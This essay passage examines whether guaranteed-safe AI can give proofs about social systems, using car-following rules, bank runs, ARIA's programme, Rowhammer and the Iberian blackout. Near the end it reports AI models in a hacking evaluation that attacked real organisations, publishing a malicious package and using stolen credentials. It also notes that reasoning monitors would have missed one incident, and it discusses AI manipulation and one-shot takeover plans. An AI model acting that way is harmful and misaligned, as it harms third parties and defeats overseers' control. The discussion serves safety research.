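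Such a list is much harder to write for a bank. Withdrawals may depend on rumours, on interest rates elsewhere or on how easy the bank's app makes it to move money, and nobody has a short range of constants that covers all the possibilities. A developer could add a vague theory under which any amount of withdrawals is equally likely, but it may soon carry too little weight to affect the check. Suppose it gives each day's actual total a probability of 1%, while an ordinary theory gives that total 10%. The vague theory's weight relative to the ordinary one then falls by a factor of ten every day, and after six uneventful days it is a millionth of what it was.

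A more specific pessimistic theory causes the opposite problem. Suppose it predicts that customers will behave normally until a certain kind of rumour spreads, and that half of them will then withdraw their money within a day. Until the rumour spreads, its predictions are exactly the same as the ordinary theory's, so no amount of ordinary data changes the two theories' relative weights. The conclusion then depends on the prior, which is somebody's judgement. The cruise control log had the same weakness, because nobody could use it to tell a true theory from a false one until someone disconnected the controller.

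One can also form pessimistic theories about the tank, such as one in which debris reaches the outlet tomorrow. An engineer can put debris in the outlet and measure what happens, but a bank cannot responsibly start a rumour to see how many customers leave.

### Programs that people can read

Another proposal is to have language models write the theories as probabilistic programs, which are simulations in code that draw a random value for each unknown quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human experts could then audit the programs. They would place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4 of their ranking, depending on how thorough the audit is.

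A program for the tank would repeatedly draw a value of C, calculate the outflow and update the level. An auditor could confirm that the water balances, and might notice that no line allows C to fall when debris arrives. Nobody can find such an omission by reading the weights of a neural network. In a program for a bank, one line might make withdrawals rise by 30% after a rumour. An auditor can see and challenge that number, but may have no experiment that would show whether it is right. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties, and doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

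The 2026 agenda *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes automating part of the audit. A language model writes a program in a language that verification software can analyse, the software reports inconsistencies and counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. An agent then acts on the revised program and collects new data, and the cycle repeats. The new data are needed to show where the program is wrong about the world, because the software can only detect that a program contradicts itself or violates its specification.

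The agenda's example is a warehouse delivery robot that, after training in the main corridor, finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive through it. The proposed safeguard is to mark the route as uncertified until there are enough data. A related method, safe policy improvement, accepts a change in behaviour only if every model that fits the data predicts an improvement. So far this method works mainly on problems small enough to list every state in a table, and it needs a lot of data.

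Unfamiliar cases are easier to flag in a warehouse than in an economy. A robot's position shows whether it has been there before, but a bank's data may look normal on the first day that customers know how the bank's AI system treats them.

### From dangerous plans to accurate models

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can become as dangerous as they fear, it is reasonable to assume that people can also create sufficiently accurate world models. Many of the scenarios that worry them most involve an AI system that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. Such a system would presumably have to predict the effects of its actions well.

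However, carrying out a plan requires a less accurate model than guaranteeing that the plan is safe. Suppose an AI system asks ten employees for a password, and each has an independent 30% chance of complying. The system will get at least one password 97% of the time, even if it can't predict what any particular employee will do. To guarantee that nobody complies, a developer would need a model that correctly predicts how all ten will respond.

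A planner can also correct its course. As with the feedback controller in Peet's lecture, that lets it succeed with a rough model.

Causing harm can also take less knowledge than preventing it. A saboteur can make the tank overflow by plugging the outlet and leaving the valve open, without knowing C, but an engineer who wants to rule out an overflow has to establish that C stays above 0.553.

Even if a dangerous system did have an accurate model, people might not be able to use it for a proof. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly, but Vafa and colleagues could not extract a consistent force law from it.

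The argument is more convincing for plans that allow no second attempt. Suppose an AI system tries to seize control of a company's computers, and its operators would shut it down after one failure. To succeed reliably, it would have to predict the operators' reactions correctly the first time, which would show that those reactions were predictable. But the system could choose a plan and a moment for which its predictions were good, whereas a guarantee has to hold for any plan the system proposes, at any moment.

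Supporters could reply that a safety check can also correct errors as it goes. The verifier can approve one short step and compare the result with the prediction before considering the next, so the model has to be accurate only over a short period. This is a good answer wherever there is a safe way to stop, such as when the tank's valve can close in time. It helps much less with actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing false medical advice that a million people read within the hour.

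Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety. Any method depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a fair reply to critics who would rely on testing alone, since testing also depends on future conditions resembling past ones. But it does not make an accurate model easier to build, and some specifications, such as one that forbids any harm to a bank's customers, may be impossible to guarantee by any method.

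## Bounding what people may do instead of predicting it

The proof for the water tank held however the operator moved the valve, because the supply pipe limited the inflow. Nobody had to predict what the operator would do. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want to handle human behaviour in general the same way. The world model would include everything people might do, and the verifier would check that a plan is safe in every case. If this works, the lack of laws of human behaviour matters much less, because a proof needs only limits on what people can do.

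### Sets of behaviours

Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic if it lists what may happen without assigning probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the world model a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the safety specification for all of them. For some purposes, "withdraws between 0 and 60 euros a day" is a complete description of a bank customer. Such a model can stay readable even where nobody can understand the reasons for the behaviour.

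The set must be an overapproximation, like a sound abstraction of a machine. It must include at least everything the real people can do, because leaving out one real behaviour can make the proof worthless.

Nondeterminism is a way to express Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without known probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where the odds are known, as in a dice game.

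Many systems involve both. Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses, one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a pharmacist checks each one. If the model allows the pharmacist to do anything, the worst case is one who approves everything, and the chance of a dangerous dose reaching a patient is 1 in 1,000. If the hospital can show that its pharmacists stop at least 80% of dangerous doses, the chance is at most 1 in 5,000. In general, the verifier calculates

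the highest probability of harm under any behaviour in the set

and compares it with the limit. It cannot use the average, because nobody knows how to weight the behaviours.

### The gap to the car in front

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applies this idea to traffic. The paper, written at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The simplest rule sets how far a car must stay behind another on a single-lane road.

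In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for a moment before its driver or computer reacts. The minimum gap is then

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it is sure to manage afterwards, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

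Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m before it brakes and another 60.5 m before it stops, a total of 81.5 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the difference is 56.5 m.

Comparing stopping distances is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

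To extend the proof to a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the rear car to respond whenever the gap falls below the minimum. It has ρ seconds to react, and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen during or between these episodes, so the whole journey is free of collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, leaving the control choices nondeterministic, and proves that no collision occurs along the lane. The paper also translates the verified model into Python code and derives monitors that measure how well a simulation agrees with the model.

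The proof depends only on how hard the front car can brake, and the grip of its tyres limits that. On a dry road, ordinary tyres allow roughly 8 to 10 m/s². The proof holds whatever the driver's reason for braking, whether the driver has seen a child, dropped a phone or wants to cause a crash.

| Front car's hardest braking (B) | Rear car's braking (b) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
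| 8 | 4 | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 | 4 | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| No limit | 4 | 81.5 m | 830 |
| 8 | 8 | 26.25 m | 2,300 |

The last column assumes cars 5 m long that all keep exactly the minimum gap. With no limit on B, the rule treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

They therefore want regulators to choose a reasonable value for B rather than set it at the physical limit, since the rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. Some cars can brake harder than that value. If the rule assumes 8 and the front car manages 10, the rear car could hit it at up to about 6 metres per second. Even a limit based on tyre grip would not cover every case, because a car that runs into a fallen tree stops far more sharply than its tyres could stop it. The rule needs very few assumptions about how drivers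 behave, but choosing B is partly a judgement about which events to ignore.

### Safe from blame

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car required to avoid every such position would never leave the parking lot. They instead specify that the car must never cause an accident and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

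This standard comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules permit assertive driving but forbid aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Related methods use the same standard to narrow the set of behaviours they consider. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and colleagues that calculates everywhere other road users could go, but leaves out behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash. The resulting guarantee covers the next one or two seconds.

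One reader of the online essay *proveably safe self driving cars* objected that its safety proof assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, so a car could satisfy it while driving recklessly among people who don't. The author replied that the claim was only that the car would not cause accidents, and that the rules do require caution. On a residential street, for example, a car must always be able to stop at least 50 cm from a pedestrian. Another reader, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world and suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions". Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions. The author liked the suggestion and changed the essay's title.

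Dietterich's name is more accurate. A guarantee against being at fault is still useful on roads, where courts have spent a century deciding who is at fault in a collision. It would be much less useful for an AI system that gives financial advice. If a customer misunderstands the advice and loses their savings, there is no comparably settled view of whether the system caused the loss.

### Silicon Valley Bank

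Some events outside physics also have firm limits. For example, customers cannot withdraw more from a bank than they have in it, whatever they hear or believe.

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, held about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. Around 94% of this exceeded the $250,000 per customer that US deposit insurance normally covers. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

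If a developer had tried to prove that an AI system managing the bank's cash would never let it run out, the result would have depended on which limit the world model contained.

| Assumed limit on withdrawals | Basis | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% in ten days | The 2008 run on Washington Mutual, a bank of similar size | $16 billion | Exceeded on the first day |
| 40% in 30 days | A rate that international liquidity rules assume for many uninsured company deposits | $69 billion | Expected requests exceeded it on the second day |
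| 100% at any time | Customers cannot withdraw more than they have | $173 billion | Held |

The first two limits are predictions based on experience and judgement, and a proof based on either would have failed. The third is a true overapproximation, but to satisfy it the bank would have to keep all $173 billion in cash or in assets it could sell within hours at no loss. It could then make hardly any of the long-term loans that are much of a bank's purpose.

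The speed of a bank run also used to have a practical limit, because customers had to queue at a counter and only so much money could leave in a day. Online banking largely removed this limit, although nobody meant to change a safety rule. A model that relied on the old limit would have gone wrong even if customers' wishes had not changed.

### Limits that somebody can lift

Where no natural limit is tight enough, an institution can impose one, although somebody can usually lift it again.

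US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they stop for the day. The last rule limits a day's fall to roughly 20%, although prices can jump past the mark before trading stops. The first rule only pauses trading, and the index can keep falling afterwards. On 16 March 2020 it halted trading just after the market opened, and the index still finished the day 12% down. No rule limits the total fall over a week.

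Withdrawal limits work in a similar way. In June 2015 the Greek government closed the country's banks for several weeks and limited cash-machine withdrawals to €60 per card per day. If a bank has issued a million cards, at most €60 million can leave through its machines each day, whatever rumours spread. A company can likewise give an AI purchasing agent an account that rejects any payment that would take the day's total above $1,000. The agent then cannot spend more than $30,000 in 30 days, even if every seller deceives it. But the cap limits only the money spent, and an agent could do a great deal of damage with $50, for example by paying to publish a customer's medical records.

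| What is limited | What sets the limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A car's braking | Tyre grip | Nobody during the drive |
| Total withdrawals from a bank | Account balances | Nobody, unless the records are wrong |
| Cash withdrawals per day | A government order and the machines' software | The government, or whoever controls the software |
| A stock market's fall in a day | Exchange rules | The exchanges and their regulator |
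| An AI agent's spending | The payment account's settings | The account's owner |

These rules can change quickly. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the US authorities promised to protect all its deposits, including those above the $250,000 limit. That promise would have invalidated any proof that used the limit to bound the payout.

A limit can also change the behaviour it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It took effect twice in the first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. Trading still stopped both times, as a proof would require. But a world model that treated investors' behaviour as independent of the rule would have predicted far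 fewer halts.

A guarantee about an AI system must account for the people who can lift a limit as well as the people the limit restrains. If the system can send messages to the account's owner, the owner's decisions belong in the model, and a cautious model has to include the possibility that the owner raises the cap. If the payment software delays any increase by 48 hours, the old cap holds for that time even if the owner agrees to everything. The guarantee then covers only the next 48 hours, but it no longer depends on the owner's judgement, as long as nobody can bypass the software.

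### When the set is too large

Loose limits can make a car too cautious to drive well, even when the limits are correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that may change lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust. This is a valid interpretation of being careful, but in heavy traffic the car would wait for a very long time and block the road behind it. One reader of the essay on self-driving cars expected every simple safety check either to restrict the car so much that it cannot drive well or to permit behavior that nobody can prove is safe.

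Judging by the table of gaps, this seems too pessimistic for following another car. Raising B from 8 to 10 lengthens the gap by only 5 m, and better brakes on the rear car shorten it by more than that. An engineer can therefore offset caution about people by improving the machine. The bank has fewer such options, because moving from the second limit to the third means giving up most of its lending.

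David Dalrymple outlines a version of guaranteed-safe AI in *A list of core AI safety problems* and accepts the risk of useless bounds. In the discussion below it, he argues that verifiers can always produce sound bounds on a probability in finite time, but that the bounds may be too loose to justify using a plan. The plan then stays unused, so the failure is "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment rather than a runaway AI system. That is true as long as people don't use plans that fail the check. A company whose check rejects nine plans in ten will be under pressure to loosen the model's assumptions, and if it does, later approvals will be weaker evidence that a plan is safe.

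### How often the model may be wrong

We can rarely be certain that a set of human behaviours includes everything people might do, so a guarantee also needs a figure for how often they act outside it. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, this figure is ε, the chance of an error per step, and the guarantee over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| ε | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Steps before the guarantee drops below 99% |
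|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | About 10,000 |

If a step is a day, 10,000 steps is 27 years. If a step is a second, it is less than three hours.

The formula also requires the chance of an error at each step, given no errors so far, to stay below ε. Suppose a model of a city's traffic is wrong on exactly one day in every 1,000, and that day is equally likely to be any of them. Each day taken alone has a 0.001 chance of error, but an error within the 1,000 days is certain. The chance of getting through them without an error is therefore zero, not the 37% the formula gives.

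Researchers could measure ε for some human behaviour. For example, they could fit recorders to many cars and count how often drivers brake harder than B. As with the cockpit crews, if no driver braked harder than B in about 3,000 randomly chosen emergency stops, researchers could be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001.

A model of a whole city gives only one observation a day. Reaching the same result would take more than eight years without an error, and showing an error rate of one in a million would take about 8,000 years. Watching many cities at once would be faster, but their errors would not be independent, because a recession or an election affects them all. Nobody could assume, either, that people behaved the same way throughout.

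Deploying the AI system can also change ε. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this argument about traffic simulators. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. The program's developers then replace it with a new one that has a one-in-100-million probability of making a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that reaction, because the old program never provoked it. Its accuracy for the old program is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy for the new one. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving program itself.

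People may also adapt after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from the early years. For the car-following rule, this matters only if drivers start to break its assumptions, for example by cutting in closely. A wide enough set of allowed behaviors already includes most changes of habit. This is an advantage over a fitted model of average driving, which any change of habit could make inaccurate.

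So ε for a society is mostly an expert judgement. It can still be useful for comparing plans, but nobody knows nearly enough to justify a figure of one in a million.

### The challenge to bound a mind

In an online discussion, one critic asked defenders of guaranteed-safe AI to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A persuasive message has no known maximum effect, and studies of persuasion report the average effects of the messages that researchers tried.

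One simple overapproximation is that a person who has read a message may do anything they are physically able to do. This is certainly sound, and it is sometimes useful. If the reader is a warehouse worker who can only open and close one valve on a tank, and the tank is safe with the valve in any position, then no message to that worker can make it overflow, and the engineer can ignore what the worker thinks. But the same assumption about a million voters, or about one official with access to a weapons laboratory, allows almost any disaster, so the verifier would reject every plan that involved sending them a message.

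One defender proposed limiting the message instead. The proposal assumes that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than N bits of information, so it lets the AI system communicate at most one bit per use and allows fewer than N uses. The system might limit itself to one bit by proving that its solution to a problem is correct and unique, because it could then choose only between giving that solution and staying silent.

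Choosing N is difficult, as the defender admitted. With 20 bits, a system can choose among about a million messages, and nobody has shown that the worst of them would be harmless. Even a one-bit answer can do damage if the question is whether a bank is about to fail. The limit also rules out ordinary conversation, since a page of English contains a few thousand bits. And a system could leak extra information through side effects, such as how long it takes to answer.

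Dalrymple's list instead uses Knightian uncertainty about people to discourage interference with them. The planner loses points if the world departs from what would have happened without powerful AI systems. On its own, this rule would reward the planner for controlling people so that they behave as expected. Dalrymple therefore wants the model to be largely agnostic about human decisions, and expects that the planner's best way to limit the largest possible departure will then be to leave people alone.

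A reader asked how the penalty would work in detail, since almost any useful plan changes the future in countless small ways, and the penalty has to permit those changes while still forbidding propaganda. Dalrymple answered partly by restricting what the system produces. The system would only supply a plan with a proof that it meets a specification people had already written, and would not argue with anyone about values. Dalrymple also conceded that somebody could misuse the method by replacing the agnostic model with a detailed model of how people respond to language. The proposal is a reasonable way to avoid training a manipulator by accident, but the reader's question about the penalty remained largely unanswered.

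Defenders also rely on runtime monitoring. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. This objection is weak because the guarantee holds only if the model matches the real system, and the monitor checks for that match, as it did for Mitsch and Platzer's tank.

The more serious problem is that a monitor helps only if there is time to act after the alarm. The water balance guaranteed the tank's controller at least 15 seconds, even with the outlet completely blocked. Nobody has a comparable minimum for a rumour spreading among a bank's customers, and shutting down the AI system that started the rumour would not make the customers forget it.

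## Whether guaranteed-safe AI must keep to physical and digital systems

Even if every premise of the argument for staying close to physics were true, it would not quite follow that engineers must confine guarantees to physics-dominated domains. The premises concern economies, institutions and human responses, so they don't rule out guarantees for computer programs, which are not physics-dominated systems. A programmer can prove, without mentioning mass or energy, that a sorting program sorts every possible list. Anyone who accepts the premises should therefore allow guarantees for digital systems too, which leaves the question of whether anything else qualifies.

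### Who wants to restrict what

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, hold that formal systems can precisely describe the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems, and they do not limit guaranteed safety to the first two. Their main tool is the provable contract, in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory, release it from drones and spread their message with social media bots. Provable contracts would block every stage. The design system would release only designs proved safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not run without a proof, and the bots could not post without proof that they were human.

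Most of these contracts don't need a model of society. A drone only has to follow a rule that it stays on the ground without a valid certificate. A platform can use proof of humanness to keep bots out without modeling what its readers believe, although a person can still post the same propaganda. The design stage is harder, because "safe for humans" requires a model of human biology that nobody has. The example therefore supports guarantees about access controls better than it supports the claim about social systems.

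Andrew Dickson, who doubts that physics can support proofs about the world, objected in 2024 that no engineered system has guarantees as strong as those proposed for AI. Engineers used a formal tool to check the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but that check proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson expects that such guarantees won't cover the most serious AI threats. For example, the developer of a chatbot cannot know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger.

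Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on current and near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. He would welcome better software security, but sees it as at most part of an AI safety agenda. Others reply that a developer's safety plans achieve little if somebody can steal the AI model.

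In a 2025 reply to the critics, Ammann concedes much of this. Ammann thinks the method suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, but not problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out. Ammann still considers grids, supply chains and research processes suitable, and expects many narrow applications to add up to broad protection.

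Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann replies that a world model at least makes explicit the assumptions that every safety method needs. Making them explicit does not help anyone decide where a guarantee is justified. An assumption that withdrawals would not exceed 9% would have failed at Silicon Valley Bank whether or not it was stated.

### ARIA's changes of direction

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, proposed grids, supply chains and clinical trials as early demonstrations of the method. It set aside entertainment, media, advertising and sales. Dalrymple's stated reason was that reliability matters less in those businesses, and he did not claim that people's responses to advertisements are impossible to model.

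Two of the plan's criteria for selecting applications are directly relevant to the restriction. An application should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that tiny differences in starting conditions do not make the forecast unreliable. Neither criterion refers to physics. A network of warehouses could meet both. Macroeconomics would probably not meet the first, because economists still dispute whether their main models forecast well. Dalrymple's longer list of candidates included epidemiology, research planning and robots that work around people.

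The plan also contains an example of a safety specification:

probability that someone comes to harm if the AI controller acts, but would not if it did nothing < 1 in 10,000

An engineer can simulate the same hour of a power grid's operation with and without the controller. The same comparison for an AI system that gives career advice depends on what each person would have done without the advice, which nobody can observe.

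In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier AI had improved faster than expected. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple now thought that many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The leading candidate for a demonstration became a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. Dalrymple's reasons for choosing such applications were that information technology gives faster feedback, which matters if AI is going to change society sooner, and that people will need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own.

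The May 2026 plan made cybersecurity the initial focus. In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the total budget as £59 million and lists an open call for cybersecurity projects.

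ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is not evidence that guaranteed-safe AI must keep to physical and digital systems. ARIA did not say that it made the change because social systems lack laws, and its new plan keeps grids, supply chains and clinical trials as later applications.

The new plan does set a weaker verification goal for some sciences. For climate, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests researchers may need to shift "the verification target from correctness to consistency". This work is meant to improve scientific models and the decisions based on them, not to certify an autonomous system.

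A model is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another, and correct if it describes the real system. A consistency check would pass all three versions of the earlier tax rise, although at most one matches what households do and one breaks the deficit cap. The check could still catch errors, such as an epidemic model in which schools are closed in one equation and full in another. But it cannot establish that a policy is safe, so in these fields the programme would give up the guarantee about outcomes.

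### Models that hold by construction

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, sorts world models by the laws they have to respect: physical, digital, social or scientific. In a digital system, these laws define what each instruction in a program does. The designers of a programming language choose them rather than discovering them by experiment, and engineers then build machines that follow them. Lee's remark that engineers judge an object by how well it fits the model applies most fully to digital systems.

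Proofs about software can therefore be very strong in practice. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that used formally verified software, including the operating-system core seL4. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

However, a program runs on physical hardware, and people connect that hardware to other machines. Either can make a digital model false.

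### Changing memory without writing to it

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website about the dangers of superintelligence, describes how an attacker can change a computer's memory despite a proof that this is impossible. The proof might show, from the computer's circuit diagram and the ideal behaviour of its transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. But in the Rowhammer attack, the program accesses cells 1 and 3 so rapidly that the electrical disturbance alters the cell between them. The page concludes that proofs which look comforting in theory do not always matter much in practice.

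*GPUHammer* (2025) explains that repeatedly activating one row of memory makes charge leak from the next row until a stored bit flips. The number of activations needed has been falling in memory for ordinary processors. Manufacturers added a defence that tracks the most frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours, but attackers got past it by repeatedly activating more rows than it could track. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites attacks from 2025 and 2026 on the newer DDR5 memory and on graphics processors.

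Rowhammer shows that a proof about a digital system depends on physics, but once engineers know about the disturbance, they can include it in the model. Suppose tests show that no bit flips below 10,000 combined activations of the neighbouring rows, and that the memory allows one activation every 50 nanoseconds. An attacker could reach 10,000 in half a millisecond, while the routine refresh comes only every few tens of milliseconds. Now suppose the memory counts each row's activations and refreshes its neighbours after 4,000. A cell between two hammered rows then receives at most 8,000 disturbances between refreshes, so it keeps its value. The new proof assumes that only adjacent rows matter and that the tested chips included the weakest ones.

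Engineers can test both assumptions in a laboratory. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to measure how often such disturbance makes a whole system fail. It also cites research on attacks that exploit the timing of row-counting defences. A defence that protects the contents of memory can thus give an attacker a new way to learn secrets, which a specification about bit flips would not cover.

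### A simulation with a way out

A mistaken belief about a network's connections caused a different failure in 2026. The AI company Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had attacked three real organisations during such tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built it.

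In one case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs before its report, and later found a fourth incident in runs the review had missed.

Anthropic had not offered a formal proof that the tests were safe. A theorem prover could have correctly concluded that no attack can reach an outside computer if it assumed that no message can leave the test network, but that assumption was false because the real network was open. Dickson had warned of this problem, asking how anyone would know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them.

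An engineer could also have easily tested the false premise by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. Anthropic lists such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A monitor could have raised an alarm at the first reply from a public internet address.

Some monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have done worse. Anthropic (2026) tested new monitors of this kind in a fuller assessment in September. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. This conclusion matters for how developers train models, but a network without an outside connection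 would have contained even a reckless model.

### The Iberian blackout

Electricity grids appear on nearly every list of suitable applications for guaranteed-safe AI, and engineers know their physics well. On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. It was also the first blackout on that system to result from rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections.

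Lines that carry little power push up the voltage in an alternating-current network. To keep it down, equipment has to absorb enough reactive power, which flows back and forth in the network without doing useful work. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

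Both countries' emergency systems automatically cut off customers, but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting demand restores the balance when generation falls short, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The investigators found no single cause. Many of the physical events they describe had a rule, setting or procedure behind them.

| Physical event | Rule, setting or procedure |
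|---|---|
| Solar and wind plants absorbed less reactive power as their output fell | They ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, whatever the voltage |
| Conventional generators did not control the voltage effectively | They had to follow their target only 75% of the time, with no requirement on how they responded to changes and no economic consequence for missing it |
| About 42% of the capacity of Spain's reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, stayed disconnected | Operators switched them by hand, which took too long |
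| Generators disconnected as the voltage rose | Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect, and many protection settings departed from the requirements or from what the grid needed |
| Lightly loaded lines raised the voltage | Operators had followed an agreed procedure to damp earlier oscillations |

The fixed ratio in the first row made plants absorb less reactive power just when the grid needed them to absorb it. A plant that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 8 units if its output drops to 40 megawatts. Spanish industry associations, which have a stake in the question, said in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law had not allowed renewable plants to help control the voltage.

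A world model with perfect equations for lines and generators could still have approved the state of the grid that morning if it assumed that every generator would follow its target. A more cautious model would have assumed that each generator could do anything its equipment permits, and might have required operators to connect more reactors in advance. The first model would have mostly lacked knowledge of rules, settings and compliance.

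Engineers can check much of this. They can read a protection setting, raise the voltage at a plant's terminals in a test and record what the plant does. They could not inspect every small rooftop installation, some of which also disconnected, but they could test a sample of each model. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes, and ENTSO-E (2026) says the technology for the solutions is ready to deploy. The blackout's institutional causes therefore don't rule out guarantees for grids, but such guarantees would need more than the equations.

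### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work of writing proofs limited formal verification even where everyone trusted the model. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI was not yet powerful enough to verify code automatically at the scale they needed. AI agents now write large machine-checked proofs in days or weeks, and ARIA has redesigned its tools for large numbers of them. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

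The Anthropic incidents suggest how difficult that examination can be. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But Mythos 5 entered a security company's database with real credentials, which its malicious package had taken from one of the company's machines. A computer proved to meet that specification would have let it in. A stricter specification could require that only the owner of the credentials use them, but software cannot tell from a password alone who is entering it.

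Proofs that are quick to produce can help people find mistakes in a specification. An AI system can prove what the specification permits as well as what it forbids, so it could show a human reviewer that the specification allows the use of a stolen password. Quick proofs can also make mistakes worse, because a company whose plan fails the check can try a hundred slightly different models until the plan passes.

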